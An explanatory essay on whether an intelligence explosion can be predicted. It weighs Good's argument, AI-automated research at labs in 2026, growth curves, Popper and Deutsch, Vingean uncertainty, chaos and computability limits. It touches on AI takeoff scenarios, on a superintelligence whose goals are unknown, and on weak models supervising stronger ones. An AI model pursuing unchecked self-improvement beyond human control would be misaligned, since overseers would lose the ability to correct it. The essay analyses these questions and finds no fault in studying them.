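# Can an intelligence explosion be predicted? Criticality, determinism and the limits of forecasting self-improvement

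## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would count as predicting one?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history people discussed it outside universities, in popular books, internet forums and science fiction. In September 2026, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and many co-authors published a GovAI white paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, urging policymakers, including heads of government, to prepare for one.

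An intelligence explosion would be easier to prepare for if someone could predict it. People disagree about whether anyone can, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a forecaster would have to predict and how precisely.

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers quotes the central passage and spells out a step that Good left implicit. With that step included, the argument runs as follows.

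1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that successor, and to every machine after it.
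6. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

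Good's argument leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will happen, how far it would go and when it would occur. Machines that could design better machines might not do so, and Chalmers therefore restricts his version of the argument to a world without "defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Improvements could also continue for ever without going far. If each machine gains half as much as the one before, so that the series runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, it keeps rising but never reaches 2. Good's argument doesn't specify the size of each gain or the time each round takes. Chalmers gives only loose bounds on the timing: human-level AI within centuries, AI beyond the most intelligent human within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades again.

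### The loop in 2026

Good pictured the loop beginning with a machine that already surpassed every human, but it started earlier, with systems that do part of the work. In this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones still, with or without humans taking part. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term this broadly, even for cases where humans do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and builds its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

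In one round of the loop, roughly, researchers choose a problem, and an AI system writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the results and tries a variation. What works is used to train the next model, which does a larger share of the work in the next round. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the checks. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

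Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open research question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People are still better at choosing what to work on. But human supervision is decreasing quickly. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before.

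CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recorded in January 2026 that some observers saw the early stages of Good's loop, while others looking at the same activity saw better tools, comparable to the spreadsheet replacing paper. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) calls a process recursive only if each gain strengthens the capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation alone is not enough. Wen's survey of the research literature found systems that do this in limited settings, but no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. The evaluation group METR has since estimated that Anthropic's latest year of progress would have taken two years at the earlier pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports this estimate with some suspicion, because Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence.

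A doubled pace of research is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the loop is self-amplifying, because a loop can speed up research for years without becoming so. An explosion begins when the loop becomes self-amplifying, which may happen before any acceleration is visible from outside.

### Kinds of growth

People use "explosive" for very different patterns of growth, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by how long each doubling takes. Under linear growth a quantity gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Under exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

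Every quantity in the table starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. Each entry is the number of years a quantity takes to reach a given level.

| Level | Linear (gains 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Faster (doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year) | Faster (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
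| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time stays below two years, so the quantity passes every finite level before then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Chalmers quotes a well-known version from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, in which computing speed doubles two years after AI systems match human engineers, then again after one more year, then after six months, then after three months. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of Good's argument, since machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without becoming faster.

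If successive doublings take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, they also keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Forethought's 2026 paper highlights this neglected class of growth. Its author also doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; if an equation has a singularity at some date, something the equation omits must take over before then.

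The two faster-than-exponential columns are identical up to level 4 and differ by about a month at level 8. A forecaster with a few early, noisy measurements could not tell which path the world was on, even though only one of the equations has an end date. A steady exponential, however steep, differs from both because its percentage growth rate never changes.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting an intelligence explosion" can mean at least five things. The most basic is predicting whether one happens at all. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the September white paper treats an explosion as far from certain and names several things that could prevent it: limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. A forecaster who thinks an explosion is likely may then try to predict when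 it starts, rather than the later moment when everybody notices.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay for software at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. The delay is many months if the loop requires better chip designs, and years if it requires new chip factories. The paper puts the theoretical ceiling at roughly a hundred times the recent pace. At that speed, effective training compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) would double every day or so.

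How far the process goes before it hits physical limits is a separate estimate. Forethought very roughly estimates that software alone could increase effective compute by a factor of a trillion, and chip technology by a further factor of a million. Faster progress need not go further. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then stalls, and slower growth through hardware follows. In another, progress starts at the pace of the early 2020s, builds through chips, factories and robots, and eventually becomes extremely fast because the limits are so distant.

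The final thing one could try to predict is the state of the world afterwards, and even enthusiasts have tended to give up on it. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958, spoke of a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Good asked of the machines that later machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Yet he also thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. These views are consistent, because someone can estimate when an event will happen without being able to predict its consequences in detail.

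### How strong a prediction

Forecasts of the same event also differ in how much they commit the forecaster to. The most demanding kind gives a date, such as March 2028, for when the loop becomes self-amplifying. Such a forecast is easy to check but also easy to get wrong.

A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over many dates, usually with some left for "never". Good's "more probable than not" is a crude distribution with a single dividing line at the year 2000. One outcome rarely refutes a distribution. If the explosion began in a year to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance, the forecast was not exactly wrong. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether the events that person gives a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

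A conditional threshold has the form "if this quantity passes that value, the process takes off", and it gives no date. In Forethought's 2025 analysis, for example, progress accelerates if doubling the input to research more than doubles the output. Forethought's central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it is uncertain whether software is above the threshold of 1. Companies already sort their models by related levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched two models in November 2026, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

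A warning shortly before the event requires the least theory, because it needs only some measurable change that tends to come first. Its usefulness depends on who receives it. Two weeks may be enough for a company to halt a training run, but it is too short for a legislature to act. The white paper refers to this problem when it says that after an explosion begins "the window for action may close".

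These forms of prediction have no simple ranking. A conditional threshold may be more useful than a distribution of dates that stretches from next year to the next century, if someone can measure the quantity the threshold applies to.

### Determinism, randomness and predictability

Arguments that nobody can foresee an intelligence explosion often confuse determinism, randomness and predictability. A system is deterministic if its present state and its laws fix its future. A process is random if its present state fixes at most the odds of each outcome. Both are properties of the system itself. Predictability also depends on the observer, because it means that someone with limited knowledge, instruments and time can say in advance what the system will do.

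The motions of the Earth and Moon that produce eclipses are deterministic to a very good approximation, and they are also predictable. Decades ago, astronomers worked out the path that the Moon's shadow will take across southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027.

A thrown die is deterministic in much the same sense. Its speed, spin and angle as it leaves the hand determine which face lands on top. But a tiny difference in the throw changes the outcome, and no player can measure or control the throw finely enough to predict it. The player still has an excellent probability distribution, one sixth for each face.

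Conversely, random events can add up to a highly predictable total, as they do in radioactive decay. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present state of an iodine-131 atom determines when it will decay, so even unlimited knowledge would not let anyone predict the date. Yet half of any large sample decays in about eight days. In a sample of a trillion atoms, chance typically shifts the number left after one half-life by about one part in a million.

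So proving that AI research is deterministic, or that it involves real chance, would not settle whether anyone can forecast it.

### The claim under test

Some people claim that nobody can know in advance when an intelligence explosion will begin. The weak form of this claim is only that nobody can name the date, which few people would dispute. The strong form also rules out an informative probability distribution, a usable threshold and a timely warning. If it were true, governments could only prepare for every year in the same way. Defenders of the claim give three reasons for it.

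One argument against predictability is that future discoveries are unknowable. If today's systems need a new idea to start a self-amplifying loop, then foreseeing that idea in enough detail to predict when it will be discovered would seem to require already having it.

Another argument is that intelligence is less determined than matter. On this view, planets follow laws, but thinking, choosing and inventing follow them loosely or not at all, so the kind of calculation that predicts eclipses would not work for intelligence. This is an argument about determinism, and it needs a further step to reach a conclusion about predictability.

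The remaining argument is that a threshold can't be detected until somebody crosses it. In a system with a critical point, such as a nuclear reactor, bursts of activity die away just below that point and grow just above it. At first, the growth may be too slow for an observer to tell which side of the point the system is on.

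## Can anyone predict discoveries that have not been made?

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee discoveries comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the course of history. His targets were Marxism and similar doctrines, which hold that history follows laws toward a known end. But AI progress is also part of history and consists largely of discoveries, so his proof, if sound, would apply to it.

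### Popper's argument

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, quotes the argument in full. Its first three steps do the work:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

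Popper also concluded that no theory of history can predict revolutions the way physics predicts eclipses, and that the search for such a theory, which he called "historicism", is therefore a mistake.

The first step is hard to deny, even for someone who thinks ideas are only by-products of material conditions. The argument depends mainly on the second. Popper briefly defends it by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would have belonged to 1957. Popper also had a formal proof about whether a predictor can predict its own future results.

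Popper wrote that the argument excludes predictions only to the extent that growing knowledge influences the events in question, and that people can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the distinction between a conditional prediction, "if X happens, Y will happen", and an unconditional prophecy, "Y will happen". Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they combine conditional predictions from the laws of motion with observations of the present positions of the Earth and Moon. Popper thought this could work over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. AI research is none of these, since money, chips and people keep coming in from outside and no year repeats the one before.

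Forethought's conditional threshold for accelerating progress is a respectable prediction by Popper's own standard. He would object to the claim that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2030, unless it came with evidence that the condition holds and will continue to hold. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani makes a similar distinction, disagreeing with fellow admirers of Popper who reject all predictions about people. He accepts the economist Javier Milei's forecast that Argentine inflation would reach certain levels if the government lifted its currency controls, because anyone can check it, but he doesn't accept Milei's undated announcement of a coming economic singularity as a prediction.

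Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and nobody knows now, then nobody knows it now. It doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can predict what scientists will come to accept. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The criticism of the logic is fair, but it matters little for AI, where everyone expects new discoveries.

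The same essay mentions a simpler objection but sets it aside, though it seems the more useful one here. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted what television would do without knowing how to build a television set. In 1965, Good likewise described an intelligence explosion by its effects.

### Deutsch's stronger version

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, extends Popper's limit on prediction to probabilities, which Popper doesn't discuss in his preface. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events. He calls such attempts prophecy. If he is right, a probability distribution over dates for an intelligence explosion has no more basis than a single predicted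 date.

Deutsch explained the idea to Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, with the example of someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could supply power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Someone who had magically learned that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that the world would stop burning fossil fuels by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up. They would have been wrong too, because they couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. Deutsch adds that nobody can know in advance which parts of the future new knowledge will affect, and that even a prediction of the orbit of Mars depends on nothing intervening.

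The case against assigning probabilities to future discoveries rests on a contrast with games of chance. In Russian roulette, the player knows that the revolver has six chambers and one bullet, so a probability of one in six means something. Nobody has a comparable list of possible discoveries. As Zender puts it, people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power at all, let alone judged it unlikely. Even when the goal is clear, the best-informed person can misjudge how close it is. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he saw how to do it.

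A commenter on *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, a LessWrong post about a talk Deutsch gave in Oxford in 2011, argued that a forced bet can extract a probability for any claim. For example, a forecaster might have to bet either for or against the claim that AI research will become self-amplifying before 2030. A bet for the claim pays *p* if it is true, and a bet against it pays *q* if it is false. As *p* rises relative to *q*, the forecaster switches from betting against the claim to betting for it, and at some ratio is indifferent. If that happens when *p* is 3 and *q* is 1, then 3*P* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the forecaster's probability for the claim, so *P* is one quarter.

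This shows that people can always be made to produce a number, but not that the number is informative. Deutsch could accept the arithmetic and still say that the number reflects only the forecaster's mood. Only a record of past forecasts can settle whether it reflects anything more. Deutsch's own position has a related weakness. He holds that attempts to extract unknowable answers from present knowledge lean towards predicting bad outcomes. The post asks how anyone could know the direction of the bias if the answers are unknowable. Saying that pessimists will usually turn out wrong is itself a prediction about discoveries in general, even though it doesn't describe any of them.

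An intelligence explosion also differs from nuclear power in 1900 in that people have already thought of it. The possible outcomes can be listed: it begins in 2027, in 2028, in some later year, or never. The steps that lead to it may be missing from anybody's list. So Deutsch is right that a probability needs support from a model of the causes or a record of similar cases, but his reason for ruling out probabilities altogether does not fit this event very well.

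### Content and rate

Popper and Deutsch are more convincing about the content of discoveries than about their rate, for which computer chips are the usual counterexample. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Fifty years at Moore's revised rate is 25 doublings, which gives 77 billion transistors in 2021. Apple's M1 Max, a large laptop chip released that year, had 57 billion. Chips vary a good deal in size, so the close match is partly luck, but an error of less than one doubling in 25 is small.

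In 1975, Moore could forecast the number of transistors on a chip without being able to describe the inventions that would keep the trend going. For example, the most advanced chip factories now print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin.

Masrani answers that Moore's law was never a law, because laws hold everywhere and always, whereas trends stop. Popper considered confusing the two to be the central mistake of historicism. The history of processor speeds supports Masrani. Speeds rose from 740 kilohertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. Another twenty years at that rate would have brought them to more than 600 gigahertz, but faster chips ran too hot, and the fastest desktop processors in 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz. An engineer in 2004 who had only the curves for speed and transistor counts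 would have had little reason to trust one more than the other. Understanding what drives a trend helps, because the physics of heat explains why speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising.

Masrani also uses the distinction to separate AI forecasts from climate forecasts, which rest on physical laws. Max Daniel, the researcher he is answering, thinks the two differ only in degree. Daniel seems to be right. The greenhouse effect follows from physical laws, but the warming in 2100 also depends on how technology and economies develop. Climate scientists therefore work out what would follow from each of several emissions paths, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed.

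A worse problem with extrapolating the rate of discovery to an intelligence explosion is that the rate depends on research effort. Moore's law held because growing effort offset falling returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. When AI systems take over research, effort could jump within a few years, and the old rate would then be a poor guide unless forecasters also knew how strongly output responds to effort.

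Life insurance is a second counterexample. A mortality table gives the chance that a person of a given age will die within a year. An insurer covering 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance should expect 100 deaths, typically give or take about ten. Each of those lives depends on thoughts nobody can foresee, such as a decision to take up motorcycling or a doctor's sudden idea about a diagnosis, but the insurer still sets a premium and usually makes money. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked Deutsch about insurance companies at the talk and found the answer unsatisfactory.

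Deutsch can answer this objection, because he wrote "significantly affected", and new knowledge hardly changes death rates within a year. Pensions are a harder case for him, because a pension fund's costs forty years from now depend on medicines that do not yet exist. Actuaries extrapolate the decline in death rates without naming the medicines. Their projections are informative but far from perfect, and in the late twentieth century British projections repeatedly underestimated how long pensioners would live.

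That error also shows where mortality tables fail. Accidents and recoveries average out across thousands of separate lives, but a mistake about the common trend affects every life at once. If a drug halved the rate of ageing, a fund with a million members would be no safer than a fund with a thousand. Progress in chips benefited from averaging too, since many engineers made many improvements, and a delay in one place mattered less when there was progress in another. Forecasting the rate of discovery works when progress is the sum of many modest contributions, but works badly when all progress depends on one idea.

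### Minds smarter than the forecaster

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay makes a different argument, based on who will be making the discoveries. He argued that once superhuman intelligence exists, human models of the world no longer apply. He reported that science-fiction writers, who try to imagine technology in detail, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". People now call this wall the prediction horizon. Vinge evidently thought people could still predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, because he gave a range of years for it in the same essay.

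Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the idea more precise under the name "Vingean uncertainty". A weak chess player watching a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could always predict them could also play them, and would be at least as strong as the grandmaster. But the weak player can predict with great confidence that the grandmaster will win.

Yudkowsky made this more precise in 2008 with a thought experiment about Garry Kasparov. Suppose the weak player assigns a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and these probabilities prove accurate over many games. Now suppose a machine chooses its moves at random according to the same probabilities. The weak player would assign the same probabilities to the machine's next move as to Kasparov's, but the machine would play far worse. So the confidence that Kasparov will win comes from knowing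 what he is trying to achieve and how good he is at it, not from predicting his individual moves.

This limits how far the chess example applies to a superintelligent AI. The rules of chess set the player's goal. If nobody knows what an AI system is aiming at, knowing that it is extremely capable supports only vague predictions, such as that it will tend to achieve its goals.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the negative half of the idea into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions, even if they know its final goals.

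This result is modest because it only rules out predicting all decisions accurately. Some of a superior player's decisions are easy to predict, such as taking the checkmate when it is one move away. The proof also treats predicting a decision as the same ability as reaching it by one's own understanding, but someone who is terrible at chess can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it. The proof still holds if "person" means an unaided person, but then it doesn't cover a laboratory that can run a copy of its system in a test environment first.

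Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, had earlier sketched a proof of similar form that would make forecasting easy. It argues that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one, so intentional self-improvement is impossible and there will never be an explosion. The same reasoning would rule out chess programs that play better than their programmers, yet people have built programs that beat everyone. The paper is more convincing when it lists what nobody knew, including the minimum intelligence needed to start the loop and whether the process would take seconds or years. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky making a similar admission in 1966, that "It is hard to say how close we are to this threshold". Unlike the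 proofs, these remarks concern the onset, but they describe ignorance of a quantity that somebody might one day measure.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo finds the idea of a prediction horizon unremarkable. He argues that if a singularity is a point beyond which nobody can predict, then the stock market is already "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. Society has repeatedly changed in ways that few people foresaw, such as the sexual revolution for people in the early 1950s and widespread literacy for people in the 1440s.

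Szabo's point undercuts, as he intended, the idea that unpredictability would set an intelligence explosion apart. It is also rather encouraging for forecasters. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a particular street three weeks from now, but they can say how often it rains there at that time of year. Traders who can't tell whether a share will rise or fall tomorrow still estimate how much it is likely to move. One difference from Vinge's case is that meteorologists and traders have long records to work from, while nobody has a record of superhuman intelligence.

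### The onset and the aftermath

The arguments that we cannot predict minds smarter than ours mostly concern the aftermath of an intelligence explosion. At its onset, when the loop becomes self-amplifying, the actors may still be people, companies and AI systems that exceed humans at some tasks and not at others. Some of those systems are already good enough for Vingean uncertainty to apply to their work. Anthropic's engineers could hardly have listed the changes that Claude Mythos Preview would make to the training code they asked it to speed up. But a forecaster could reasonably have expected a larger speed-up than earlier models achieved, and a forecast of the onset needs expectations of that kind.

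Popper's and Deutsch's arguments apply more directly to the onset, but how much they matter there depends on whether the loop needs an idea that nobody has had. The missing idea could plausibly concern how to choose research problems, which people still do better than AI systems. Perhaps machines will acquire that judgement only through a way of learning that no one has invented. The date of the onset would then depend on the date of a single discovery, which is where trends and averages help least. Forecasters could still consider how many people and machines are searching and how long comparable problems took to solve. They would get a wide distribution, and like Wiles they might be hours from the answer without knowing it.

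The other possibility is that AI systems will acquire research judgement through more of the training that already works. Then the onset depends on computing power, money and the pace of familiar kinds of improvement, some of which people have forecast quite well. Early in the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found particular abilities harder to predict. On one test where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Since the onset depends on abilities, a smooth curve for loss doesn't by itself yield a date.

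If known methods are enough to start the loop, an unforeseen better method could start it sooner but could not stop the known ones from working. A sound forecast from known methods would therefore give something like a latest date, provided that people keep up the effort. Deutsch's nuclear example shows that they might not, since many countries decided to build fewer reactors even though the reactors worked.

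## Is intelligence less determined than a physical system?

The claim that intelligence is less determined than matter starts from a real difference between minds and planets. A chemist's next idea depends on what she has read, what she happened to notice yesterday and what she is trying to achieve. She can also find out what others expect her to do and do something else, which a planet cannot. Human and artificial minds produce AI progress, so its course might seem as impossible to calculate as the chemist's next idea.

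The obvious objection is that an AI system runs on a computer, which is a physical system that engineers have worked hard to make deterministic. Its circuits treat every voltage as either a 0 or a 1, so a slight disturbance disappears at the next step instead of building up. In most of the physical world, by contrast, small disturbances can grow. Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

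There are some minor exceptions. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, though the random numbers usually come from a program that repeats them when given the same starting value. When many chips add up long lists of numbers, the rounding can depend on the order in which results arrive, so the same question sometimes gets a slightly different answer. Engineers can remove this variation too, but the system then runs somewhat slower.

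Taken literally, the claim is wrong about machines. Its defenders could instead mean that minds magnify small errors, that nobody can compute what minds will do faster than they do it, that minds react to predictions, or that the figures available to forecasters are consistent with too many outcomes.

### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather by typing in numbers from a printout. The computer had been working with 0.506127, but the printout showed only 0.506. After a couple of simulated months, the new run looked nothing like the old one. In 1963 Lorenz published a theory of this sensitivity to small differences in starting values, which is now called chaos.

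Lorenz's program was deterministic and his computer worked perfectly, so Turing's point applies to the machine but not to every program that runs on it. A program that always gives the same result from the same starting numbers can still give very different results from slightly different ones. AI systems do this routinely. Changing one word in a request can change what an agent does for hours.

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially until it is as large as the ordinary variation in the system. If the error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, *E*, which takes *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Because of the logarithm, using better instruments to halve the initial error extends the forecast by only *d* days.

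Suppose weather stations measure temperature to within 0.1 degrees, errors double every day and a half, and a forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. The error has to grow 64-fold, which is six doublings, so the forecast lasts nine days. With instruments ten times as accurate, the error has to grow 640-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings, or 14 days. Instruments a hundred times as accurate would give 19 days. If the error instead grew by a fixed amount each day, equal to its original size, the first tenfold improvement would extend the forecast from 63 days to 639.

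These numbers are roughly realistic. Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days, and simulations suggest that tenfold better starting data would extend that by up to five days. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit of useful forecasts about one week beyond what forecasters now achieve.

Chaos therefore rules out some forecasts about AI research, such as which agent will find which improvement and when. It interferes much less with forecasts of totals. If researchers train the same model twice from different random starting values, the resulting weights have almost nothing in common, but the two models usually predict text about equally well, though particular abilities vary more between runs.

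It can be surprisingly easy to predict when an exponentially growing quantity will reach a given level. Suppose a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. A forecaster who misjudges its present level by 10% will misdate any future level by less than a month, because the error in the date depends on the logarithm of the error in the level. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more. If ten doublings remain, a doubling time of seven months instead of six moves the date by ten months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that small changes in how fast AI progress accelerates can make a dramatic difference to when things happen. Such uncertainty about the growth rate is a good reason for wide error bars, but economists face the same problem when they forecast national debt.

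### Systems without shortcuts

Even if a system is deterministic, there may be no quick way to work out what it will do. Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-digit number, the program replied with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system "computationally irreducible" if the quickest way to find out what it will do after a million steps is to carry out the million steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black,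 white, white, and so on. Wolfram could find no pattern in the sequence.

Even so, the middle cell has been black about half the time in every long run that people have computed, and it is reasonable to predict the same for the next million steps. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of simple systems of this type into blocks and kept only a summary of each block. Some systems that were irreducible cell by cell turned out to have predictable large-scale behaviour.

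The same distinction applies to a laboratory. To find out exactly what its agents will do in a month of research, the staff may have to let them work for a month. But the staff can estimate what share of a certain kind of task the agents can complete by testing them on a few hundred examples.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, looks like a more serious obstacle. It concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property, such as squaring every number they receive, and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

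The proof relies on Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for squaring programs. Given any program P, they could write a program Q that takes a number, runs P, and then squares the number. Q squares the number if P stops and produces nothing if it doesn't, so checking Q would reveal whether P stops. Since no procedure can do that for every P, there can be no perfect checker.

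Once "better" is defined, producing a better AI researcher is also a property of a program's behaviour, so there can be no perfect general test for programs that improve on themselves. But the theorem only excludes a test that is right about every possible program, however long the program runs. It allows a test that works for one particular system, or for nearly all the systems that companies build, or that sometimes returns "don't know". It also doesn't apply to questions with a deadline. Whether an AI system will make some training code four times faster within a day can be settled by running it for a day. A forecast that the loop will become self-amplifying by 2030 has a deadline too, but waiting until 2030 to check it would give no advance warning.

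### Predictors inside the world they predict

Popper's formal proof about predictors comes from a two-part 1950 paper, which argued that even a world obeying classical physics would contain events that no machine inside it could predict. To predict its own future, a machine needs a complete description of its present state. That state includes the memory that stores the description, so completing the description changes the state. A second argument used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a machine cannot always predict whether it will be able to answer certain mathematical questions about its own information. This argument is weaker, because an engineer could build a machine that responds to all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

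Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, credits Popper with the basic point and applies it to people. He imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, watched by a "super-observer" who knows the complete state of their brain. Even if the brain is fully deterministic, the observer cannot give the person a prediction that is bound to come true, because reading it changes the brain state on which it was based. If the observer revises the prediction to account for that change, reading the revised version has its own effect, which also has to be accounted for, and so on without end. But MacKay accepts that the observer could predict the choice correctly by not revealing the prediction.

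A simple machine shows that this has nothing to do with free will or consciousness. The machine reads a prediction of which digit it will print, 0 or 1, and then prints the other one. A predictor that has to show the machine its prediction will always be wrong, however intelligent or fast it is. Yet the process is determined, and someone in the next room who knows how the machine and the predictor work can write down the correct digit beforehand. The paradox therefore limits only predictors whose predictions affect the outcome. Takács goes too far in arguing from it that determinism contradicts itself and that no omniscient predictor could exist.

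Forecasters can usually ignore the problem of predicting a system that includes them, because their influence on it is tiny. The computers that calculate Jupiter's orbit also pull on Jupiter by gravity, but too weakly to need correcting for. Complete self-prediction is also unnecessary. A person who can't list every thought they will have tomorrow can still be fairly sure of finishing a report by Friday. An AI laboratory predicting its own progress is in a similar position, as long as it only needs to know when it will reach a result and not every step along the way.

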